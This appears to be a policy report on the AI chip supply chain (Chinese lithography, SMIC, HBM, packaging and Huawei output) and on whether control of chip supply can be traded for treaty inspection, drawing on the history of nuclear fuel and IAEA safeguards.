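These forecasts disagree less about EUV than they seem to. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. If China reached the same stage in 2030 and took as long, it would begin commercial production in 2043. Low and colleagues rely on a single precedent, and China can follow a path that ASML had to discover, so a date several years earlier than theirs would not be surprising, although a date in the 2020s would be.

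The DUV date probably matters more for a treaty than the EUV date. Domestic DUV machines would let China make many more of its current chips without buying anything the Dutch government can block, while EUV would let it make better chips. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It can still buy one immersion model, although a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to stop those sales too.

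### Advanced logic

*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC is the only Chinese foundry (a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs) at the 7-nanometre level. Its plants ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about that far behind until at least 2030.

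SMIC also wastes more silicon. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman gave its reported yield as below 50 per cent, against TSMC's 90. Yield depends on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which 70 per cent of dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. If defects fall at random, the share for any other size is:

share of good dies = 0.7^(area in mm² ÷ 137)

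That gives a yield of 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die and 35 per cent for a 400 mm² one. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, while its predecessor used two of about 665 mm². A 12-inch wafer holds roughly 140 of the 400 mm² dies, of which about 50 would work.

Analysts disagree about whether wafers or memory now limit Chinese AI chip output. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) blames SMIC's lack of capacity, while Epoch AI blames memory. A rough calculation supports Epoch AI's view, at least for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 50 good dies a wafer, and with a fifth of the packages failing, Huawei would need about 54,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's estimated capacity. Wafers could still be the limit if SMIC's yields are much worse than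 assumed here, or if phone chips and other chip designers take most of its output.

Huawei has also obtained dies from TSMC. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through the company Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei's shell companies. TSMC says it obeyed the rules, and it stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the case. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies and has about three-quarters of an H100's peak speed. If every die worked, 2 million would supply 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

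Those dies left TSMC before packaging, so an inspector on its CoWoS lines would have missed them. An inspector at the wafer plant could have identified them by comparing their circuits with those of a known Huawei processor, as reverse engineers later did. This weakens the case for reducing inspections at logic plants if money runs short.

### Memory

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a smaller firm, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

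It is unclear whether this expansion is on schedule. In Epoch AI's model, about 240,000 Ascend chips use Chinese-made HBM this year. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Either the model overestimates Chinese production in 2026 or some of this memory is foreign. An inspector could settle the question with CXMT's production records, which outsiders do not have.

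A shortage of HBM also makes counting memory a less reliable way to count chips. Epoch AI thinks that half of Huawei's 2026 output, some 750,000 950PR chips, uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Inspectors who counted only HBM stacks would miss these chips. The 950PR is better suited to the first stage of answering a user's request than to other AI work, so missing it may matter less for a limit on training. Even so, inspectors in China would have to rely on wafers and packaging much more than inspectors in Taiwan would.

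The shortage could ease considerably by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Packaging

China is strongest in packaging. Electronics companies have sent this work there for decades, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have built up experience and scale. Huawei wants to use that expertise to make up for SMIC's weaker chip fabrication. It plans to stack two layers of processor and join them through dense copper contacts, so that more transistors fit in the same area. It calls this LogicFolding. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre chip.

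American export controls don't cover most of the tools that join the layers. Besi, a leading maker of one such tool, made 45 per cent of its sales in China at the end of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year. The controls do cover tools for some of the harder steps, such as filling the vertical connections with copper. Suppliers could therefore still slow Huawei down when it tries to stack three or more layers, but they have little leverage over ordinary packaging.

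Outside China, the new capacity at Intel and other packaging firms would give inspectors more buildings to watch. It would disperse control less, because those firms would still need dies from TSMC and HBM from the same three suppliers. Inspectors could also check the newcomers' output against those deliveries. A packaging firm that handled many other products would be harder to check, because inspectors could not treat everything on its lines as an AI chip.

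### More designers, same factories

Chip design is dispersing fastest. Google's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. Amazon also has its own chip line, Trainium. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM will fall from 52 per cent in 2026 to 44 per cent in 2027. But TPUs and Nvidia GPUs both use HBM and go through the same TSMC packaging lines, so a switch from one to the other adds no plants for inspectors to visit.

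China has the same pattern on a smaller scale. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others design AI chips, and they wait for capacity on the same SMIC production lines as Huawei.

Having more chip designers makes it harder to build security features into every chip, and inspectors at the plants must learn to recognise more kinds. But it also means that no single designer can hold up an agreement by refusing to take part.

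### How far China is behind

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with a capacity of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 per cent by computing power.

Huawei plans to release a new Ascend chip every year. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Huawei expects a version of the next one, the 960, to be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The first Ascend that should come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, is the 970, due in late 2028. Nvidia will have newer chips by then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese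 HBM, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly forecasts that Huawei's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

Inside China, though, domestic chips now lead. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to take 56 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026 and chips designed by Chinese internet companies to take another 23 per cent, while foreign suppliers' share falls from 34 to 21 per cent (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). These figures are compatible with the global ones because the Chinese market is small compared with the world's. If world capacity grew from 20 to 50 million H100-equivalents over the past year, Huawei added about 3 per cent of the increase.

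The share of the Chinese market shows how much China would lose if foreign sales stopped, and the share of world compute shows how far it is from winning a race. But whether China could break a fixed limit depends on the absolute number of chips. About 106,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10^27 FLOP in nine months. Huawei will make more than eight times that many in 2026, so China already makes enough chips to break even the most lenient of the proposed bans.

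#### Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

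Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or nearer 5 per cent using Epoch AI's higher figure of 1.5 million H100s for that site. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though they could have missed some.

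Horinger has 7 per cent of the leader's capacity, but at 40 per cent of peak speed it could still reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours. Its power use would make it hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computers' power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the figure for OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites reliably reveal, would hold around 4,800 H100-equivalents if it used these Chinese chips, compared with 9,000 if it used the chips OpenAI had.

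### How visible a new chip factory is

Outsiders would probably notice a full-sized chip plant during construction. At Horinger, Epoch AI dated the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025, so analysts had 20 months to notice it. A chip plant also needs a large building, a heavy power supply and deliveries of specialised equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one layer of verification for future agreements.

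It is much harder to learn from outside what a plant makes. Cooling towers give a rough idea of a data centre's computing capacity because nearly all its electricity becomes heat inside the computers, but a chip plant's cooling needs do not show whether it is making AI processors or phone chips. Outsiders often disagree even about the capacity of data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and found that earlier estimates of the country's total capacity differed fifteenfold.

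A secret plant could also be much smaller than a commercial one. To reach 10^27 FLOP in nine months, a violator would need about 210,000 Ascend 950DTs, the training-capable version of Huawei's chip. At the yields above, that takes roughly 10,000 wafers, or about five days of SMIC's advanced output. Breaking the MIRI draft's limit in the same time would take about ten wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that anyone could hide a factory for frontier AI chips, given its size and complexity. A government that didn't care about cost could build a smaller one, but even a small line would need lithography machines and most of the other tools.

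Equipment purchases may therefore be a better clue than buildings. ASML earned about 16 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2026. Its machines are large, expensive and subject to export rules, so the Dutch government could keep a list of where they all are. Customs records could also expose a hidden shipment of chipmaking tools if the importing and exporting countries record different amounts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes such a mismatch for servers, with China recording $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

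The record of purchases has gaps. Besi publishes its Chinese sales every quarter, but EV Group, whose bonding machines matter most for LogicFolding, is private and doesn't publish its sales. Someone could also move machines already in China to another building. The larger problem is that machines bought from Chinese toolmakers never cross a border. If Low and colleagues are right, foreign governments can track most lithography machines entering Chinese plants until the mid-2030s. After that, inspectors would need access to the Chinese toolmakers as well as the plants.

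### If the present chain persists

The present supply chain for the most advanced chips will probably last until at least 2030. While it does, inspectors could count nearly all of the world's new compute at TSMC, its packaging partners and three memory companies, and would need only a few more sites to cover China's output. The United States and its allies could still withhold the best chips from anyone. An offer of chips would also be worth something to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that receiving 3 million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

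Continued concentration depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait. If war or a blockade closed TSMC's plants, the supply chain would break immediately, and governments everywhere would have a strong reason to build their own plants.

### If production spreads widely

Chipmaking could spread widely in two ways. Countries on good terms with the Netherlands could buy ASML's machines and build plants, perhaps within a few years. Other countries would have to use older machines, which becomes more realistic as better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. By Shavit's count of plants, though, even the older generations are not yet widespread.

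If advanced chip production spread to many countries, inspectors could still count chips in principle, but they would need permission from every host government, and a single refusal would leave a gap in the total. Nobody could withhold finished chips from a determined buyer. Suppliers could still withhold the chipmaking machines if ASML and any Chinese competitors agreed on who should not have them. Such a spread beyond the American alliance seems unlikely before the late 2030s. If China needs that long to make commercial EUV machines, even with heavy state support, few other countries will do it sooner.

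### If two blocs each have a few plants

The most likely change is a move towards two separate supply chains, one led by the United States and one by China. China's is already big enough to matter for a treaty with a fixed limit, but it probably won't be comparable to the US-led chain before the 2030s in a race to build the most capable AI.

The Chinese chain is concentrated too. SMIC makes the advanced logic, CXMT makes most of the HBM, and a few firms do the packaging. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building plants, which would add only a few sites. If Beijing let inspectors in, they could compare wafers, memory and finished modules as they would in Taiwan. Starting might be easier in China, since the stock of Chinese chips is still small.

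They would have to be accurate, and the margin for error will shrink as output grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, 1 per cent of Huawei's output would be 120,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in nine months. Outside estimates could not replace inspection. Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output rely on a company roadmap, reports of planned shipments and guesses about smuggling, and their range for a single year is wider than the amount an inspector would need to detect.

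The threat to withhold chips would lose its force between the two blocs only gradually, because China would still want Nvidia's better chips for years after it could manage without them. A negotiator offering chips in return for inspection would do better to act while China is short of memory, and that shortage could ease well before China has commercial EUV machines of its own. Once each side could supply itself, its reason for accepting inspectors would have to be that it wanted to inspect the other's plants.

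Leverage over other countries would depend on whether the blocs cooperated. States outside a treaty would have nowhere to buy chips if both blocs refused to sell to them, but if the blocs competed for customers, a state that disliked one bloc's conditions could buy from the other. China cannot yet offer that alternative on a large scale. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If Huawei starts exporting in volume, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to deny chips to third countries without China's help.

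## How control of nuclear fuel was once traded for inspection

In the 1960s the United States dominated the supply of nuclear fuel much as it and its allies now dominate the supply of AI chips. It was the only large seller outside the Soviet bloc, and it required buyers to accept inspection. It lost that position during the 1970s, but the inspections continued and spread. This is the closest historical test of whether control of supply can secure lasting verification.

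### Fuel on conditions

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share to 2 or 3 per cent for a power station, or above 90 per cent for a bomb. The United States had built three enrichment plants for its weapons programme, and by the mid-1950s they could produce far more than its armed forces needed.

President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and Congress changed the law the following year to allow it. A buyer's government first signed an agreement with the United States, promising to use American supplies only for peaceful purposes and to admit American inspectors. It could then buy fuel for the expected life of its reactor on the same terms as American utilities.

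The United States kept its enrichment technology secret. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, gives two reasons: an enrichment plant could make bomb material, and it would free its owner from needing American fuel, which Washington was counting on to help enforce its inspections. The U.S. State Department's 1974 *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* says that fuel sales gave Washington "leverage to obtain appropriate safeguards", even over reactors that American firms had not built.

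### From American inspectors to international ones

The IAEA, founded in 1957, was meant to be a fuel bank. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but almost none of it reached the agency. Fischer, a former IAEA official who had helped negotiate the agency's statute, explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that buyers found it simpler and quicker to deal directly with a supplier, and that the United States preferred to choose its own customers.

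In 1958 the United States gave up part of its inspection condition by letting Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six West European states, inspect its own members. The IAEA's American director, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission agreed with Cole and warned that other regions might set up similar bodies to avoid international inspection. The United States had plenty of leverage at the time, but Eisenhower went ahead because he cared more about a strong, united Western Europe in the Cold War than about inspection.

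The Euratom deal kept IAEA inspectors out of West Germany, the country Moscow distrusted most. The Soviet Union therefore had no reason to help build an inspection system, and it sided with India and other opponents until June 1963. According to Fischer, it changed its mind mainly because it was worried about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb probably also contributed.

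With Soviet support, the IAEA could write rules for reactors of every size. The United States then told its partners that IAEA inspectors would replace American ones whenever an agreement was signed or amended, except in agreements with Euratom. Every partner but Japan objected strenuously. They knew the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment and the partners still needed American fuel, so they accepted the change. IAEA inspection agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 states in mid-1964 and 78 reactors in 32 states six years later.

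This episode is the clearest example of how control of supply can secure international inspection. These governments conceded less than it appears, however, because they had already agreed to accept foreign inspectors and disagreed only about which ones.

### The end of American dominance

France never accepted dependence on American fuel. In the 1950s it proposed a joint European enrichment plant, and Washington discouraged the idea by offering Western Europe cheap fuel. France built its own plant anyway, and it started up between 1964 and 1967. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and France led a second group, Eurodif, from 1973. The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly on sales when it contracted to enrich uranium for France.

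SIPRI concludes that the Europeans mainly wanted independence and profit. They were building their own fuel industry while American fuel was cheap and plentiful, so dependence alone can be enough to make buyers build their own industry. This complicates Jensen Huang's argument that export controls drive them to do it.

Then the United States ran out of capacity. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission told customers who would need fuel by mid-1982 to sign long-term contracts by 30 June 1974. The oil crisis had made nuclear power more attractive, and orders surged. By the deadline the commission had signed contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of power stations and had requests for another 91,000. Its plants could support about 320,000 at most, 44,000 less than the combined total.

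The commission stopped signing contracts in June, except those the president had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran. It later signed some of the pending contracts, offered conditional ones to 45 foreign customers, and closed its order books. GAO warned that the United States might lose the influence it had as the dominant supplier. The Soviet Union was already offering enrichment to Western Europe and Japan at slightly lower prices.

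A supplier with nothing left to sell has little to bargain with. Chip suppliers could be in this position while TSMC's most advanced lines are full, unless governments reserve some capacity for countries that accept inspection.

### What kept the inspectors in place

By 1974 inspection no longer depended on who sold the fuel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA agreed the terms of these "comprehensive safeguards" in 1971. They covered the whole country instead of the particular reactors and fuel shipments covered by older agreements, so a treaty member that switched from American fuel to Urenco's stayed under inspection.

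Fischer recalls in *Safeguards* that volunteering for inspection had once seemed odd: "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" One reason to volunteer is to get rivals inspected too. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection if West Germany would do the same.

Equal treatment also mattered. The five Euratom states without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the treaty until they knew how the IAEA would inspect them, and Japan insisted on terms as good as theirs. Both won arrangements that gave their own inspection systems a large role. The IAEA's negotiators gave technical reasons for these arrangements. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", since neither Euratom's members nor Japan would have ratified otherwise. Their agreements took effect only in 1977, seven years after the treaty did.

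Inspection also depended on an understanding among sellers. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with material from a reactor that nobody inspected. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group a direct response to that test. Seven countries, including the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, began meeting in London in 1975, and eight more joined the next year. By then, SIPRI notes, sellers were competing for orders partly on inspection terms, so a seller could win business by demanding less. The group agreed on common guidelines in 1976 and published them in 1978.

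The guidelines were voluntary, and the group was divided. France and West Germany refused American requests to cancel agreed sales of reprocessing and enrichment technology, though both promised not to export reprocessing plants in future. The group did not make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of sale until after the Gulf War of 1991. It limited how far sellers undercut one another, but its common standard took more than 15 years to match the treaty's.

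### Tarapur

The United States tried to attach new conditions to fuel it had already promised for Tarapur, a power station near Bombay. India's foreign minister described the dispute in a parliamentary debate, the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). Under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States agreed to supply the station's enriched uranium, and India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there and to accept inspection of the American fuel. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

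The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 changed the terms by requiring buyers without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. The rule would apply to existing agreements after two years. India replied that an American law could not change an agreement already in force.

India also had little to lose by refusing. The United States was trying to open India's entire nuclear programme to inspection by threatening to withhold fuel from one power station, Tarapur. India's prime minister told parliament that no other nuclear power station in the country needed enriched uranium (Lok Sabha, 1978).

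If the United States had carried out the threat, it might also have lost the inspections it already had. In June 1980 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned Congress that if the shipments stopped, India would very likely consider itself free of its obligations. It might then extract plutonium from the used American fuel. President Carter overruled the US nuclear regulator and approved two shipments, about 38 tons in all. As with Euratom, another foreign policy goal came first. An official told The Christian Science Monitor (*India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium*, 1980) that the United States wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran.

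Despite the approval, the second shipment had still not arrived by April 1981, and American officials were suggesting that both sides end the agreement. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, according to the Rajya Sabha (1982), the upper house of India's parliament. France did so until 1993. India and the United States kept arguing about the used fuel. India said it could extract plutonium from it for any purpose once the agreement expired. *France stops supply of uranium* (Down To Earth, 1993) reports that some Indian officials saw the end of French supply as pressure to join the NPT. India never joined, but the United States still resumed nuclear cooperation with it in 2008.

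The threat to withhold fuel therefore failed to open India's other sites to inspection. But the narrower bargain, inspection of what foreigners had supplied, was more durable, and the IAEA was still inspecting some Indian plants in 1995. This suggests that chip sellers should set inspection terms before the first sale, because a buyer can treat a later demand as a breach of contract.

### Other buyers and the 1978 law

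Yugoslavia had bought an American reactor through the IAEA, which was formally the supplier. When the United States said the agreement had to be renegotiated, Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors went to Vienna to demand the agency's help. The IAEA's director general raised the matter with the American vice-president, who could not change the law. An international chip agency would face the same problem if it promised supplies that a national government could stop.

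It is harder to establish how many customers the law drove away. In a 1979 memo published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the US government complained of losing foreign enrichment customers just as the order books were reopening after five years. But some of those losses were contracts for German and Spanish power stations that had been cancelled or delayed. The closed order books had also given buyers a reason to look elsewhere before the law existed. The law probably added to their doubts about American reliability, but it did not start the move to other suppliers.

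### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the NPT, and its inspection agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, twice a year to check fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found the weapon-usable part of that fuel untouched. They also found that Iraq had spent about a decade on a secret weapons programme, with three methods of enriching uranium and many thousands of staff. Important parts of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, hidden from the inspected reactors by a high earth bank.

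Supply controls had not stopped the programme either. Iraq bought centrifuge parts abroad, chiefly in Germany. It also used electromagnetic separation, which the United States had abandoned after the Second World War for better methods. A government that does not mind the cost can use technology that no commercial supplier would choose. China could do the same by making chips with its older lithography machines.

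The head of the UN's inspection commission estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers who studied the captured documents a year later thought a crude weapon was at least three years away.

Documents that emerged in 1995 showed that Iraq had also planned to seize the inspected fuel just after one inspection and build a single bomb before the next. Inspectors had based the frequency of their visits on the amount of material in each reactor, although Iraq could have combined the fuel from both. Chip inspectors would make the same mistake if they assessed each data centre separately when one owner could link several for a single training run.

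Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its board in July 1991 that inspectors needed three things to find hidden activity: information, including from intelligence agencies, about where to look; a right to visit suspect sites at short notice; and the backing of the UN Security Council. The IAEA already had the right to demand "special inspections" at undeclared sites but had never had occasion to use it.

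Laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images showed two disguised buildings that probably held waste from the work. When the IAEA asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council merely invited it to comply. Good evidence and a legal right of access had exposed the problem, but they were not enough to get inspectors into the buildings. A 1994 deal then offered North Korea two power reactors, worth about $4 billion, if it froze its existing plants. Full inspection would wait until much of the construction was finished. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

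The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement for wider access. States that accept it must report on research, uranium production and trade in nuclear equipment, and must let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice and take environmental samples. Each state has to agree to it separately, and 144 had done so by the end of 2025. The protocol spread after any supplier monopoly had ended, which is good evidence that inspection can grow without one.

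### Supply or protection

Historians disagree about how much the offer of nuclear supplies achieved. Gibbons argues from case studies in *Supply to Deny* that it was effective in persuading states to join the NPT and similar agreements, especially after India's test, when most major suppliers made joining a condition of supply. But governments with no interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining, so some might have joined without the offer.

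Others emphasise security. In the mid-1970s Washington pressed four buyers to give up plans for sensitive plants. South Korea and Taiwan agreed, while Pakistan and Brazil resisted. SIPRI points out that the first two depended heavily on the United States for defence. Cleary likewise suggests in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that pressure works when the other government believes its whole relationship with Washington is at risk, but American policymakers were often unwilling to put the relationship at risk.

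The two explanations are partly about different outcomes. Gibbons explains why states accepted treaty obligations, including inspection, while the four cases concern giving up a plant altogether, a bigger sacrifice. The offer of supplies may have been enough for the first but not the second. Four cases are too few to prove this, and Pakistan did not get its French plant in any case, because France eventually withdrew.

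If countries accepted inspection mainly in return for American protection, the precedent is most useful for countries that rely on the United States for defence, such as Japan and South Korea. It is of little use for China, which would need other reasons to accept inspection.

### What has a counterpart in chips

Inspection could outlast the monopoly partly because the NPT and its inspection terms were in place three years before the United States stopped taking new fuel orders. Chip inspection might have a similar head start, since the present supply chain will probably last until at least 2030. But the IAEA took 14 years after its founding to establish comprehensive safeguards. A chip agency founded now that moved at the same pace would be ready in 2040, after the date when Low and colleagues expect China to have its own EUV machines.

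The arrangement also depended on the Soviet Union wanting the same restraint. It could have won customers by selling fuel without inspection, but it was among the strictest members of the suppliers' group. China would have to show similar restraint with chips once Huawei exports them in volume. So far it has no comparable agreement with the United States on what buyers must accept.

Chip sellers also have less leverage after delivery than sellers of nuclear fuel. A reactor stops when its fuel runs out, but a chip keeps working after the seller cuts off its owner. The seller can withhold only the next generation of chips, though this threat recurs every few years because chips age quickly.

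The largest difference is who accepted inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted inspectors in other countries, but the NPT did not require either of them to admit any. The Soviet Union first offered to open some of its civilian plants in 1982. Nuclear fuel is therefore a good precedent for Belfield's plan to trade chips for inspection in third countries, but a poor one for a treaty between the United States and China, where the two leading powers would have to inspect each other.

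## Whether control of chip supply can be traded for inspection today

Chip suppliers could offer a buyer finished chips, chipmaking machines or rented time on computers abroad. In return, the buyer would register the chips it already has, admit inspectors and keep its training runs below a limit. Because the machines would keep making chips after a buyer left the agreement, suppliers would probably bargain mostly with chips and rented computer time.

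### What an offer is worth to China

The supplier's bargaining strength depends on what the buyer can get without agreeing to anything:

leverage = extra compute from accepting inspection ÷ compute the buyer can make, buy or rent without it

A leverage of 1 means accepting inspection would double the buyer's chip supply. At a leverage of 0.1, accepting inspection would add only a tenth, and few governments would open their data centres to inspectors for that.

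Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, the largest part of the supply China can get without a deal. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that China's other AI chip designers together produce half as much as Huawei. If that ratio still holds, domestic output will be about 1.3 million. Epoch AI puts smuggling at 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If smugglers bring in the same amount in 2026, China can get about 1.8 million in total without a deal.

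Before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022, China supplied about 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and IFP uses that share to model a moderate export policy. The same share of Nvidia's expected 2026 output would be about 6 million H100-equivalents. Leverage would then be 6 ÷ 1.8, or 3.3.

The table extends the example, assuming that the other Chinese designers' output stays at half of Huawei's and that smuggling stays at about half a million. The 2028 row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei if it has only Chinese memory. The 2030 row uses the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei and keeps Nvidia's output at its 2028 level of nearly 100 million.

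| Year | China's supply without a deal (H100-equivalents) | Leverage if the offer stays at 6 million | Leverage if the offer is 26% of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8 million | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2028 | 2.0 million | 3.0 | 13 |
| 2030, if Chinese memory production grows very fast | 23 million | 0.3 | 1.1 |

According to these figures, the leverage has not yet started to decline. A supplier would have a stronger position in 2028 than today if its offer grew with its output. The collapse in leverage by 2030 depends on an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory production, and it will come later if the memory makers fall short.

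Sales without conditions would use up the leverage much sooner. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, examined the sale of 3 million H200s. If Washington licensed that many with no inspection terms, China's supply without a deal would rise to 4.8 million, only 3 million of the original offer would be left to bargain with, and leverage in 2026 would fall from 3.3 to 0.6. If Chinese companies could instead rent a million H100-equivalents abroad, leverage would fall from 3.3 to 2.1.

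The formula overstates the supplier's leverage in one respect, because it treats all compute as equally useful. If a treaty limited training, the buyer could use its extra chips mainly for running models. Those chips would still earn money, but they would not serve a government that wanted them to build a more powerful model.

Selling chips to China would also reduce the United States' lead. IFP expected American chip designers to make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese producers to make the equivalent of 167,000. Three-quarters of the American chips would go to American buyers and the rest to partners. If none reached China, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China that year. Smuggling of 4 per cent would reduce that to about 12 times, and the moderate export policy would reduce it to 4 times. In IFP's most permissive scenario, China would gain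 slightly more than the United States. Washington would therefore need to value inspection highly to make the offer in the table.

### How the United States has used its position

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier that wanted to attach inspection terms to its sales would need something like that system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

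#### The H20 and the H200

Before the April 2025 block on the H20, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion of these chips, with about as much computing capacity as 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the price of an H100. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it good at running models. Chinese buyers were evidently willing to pay for that, so measuring an offer of chips in H100-equivalents can understate its value to them.

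Washington lifted the block in July. By October, Chinese regulators had gone beyond their August warnings and banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. IFP thought Beijing was either protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for the B30A, a better chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300. IFP expected the restrictions to be brief or limited because Chinese factories could not meet demand.

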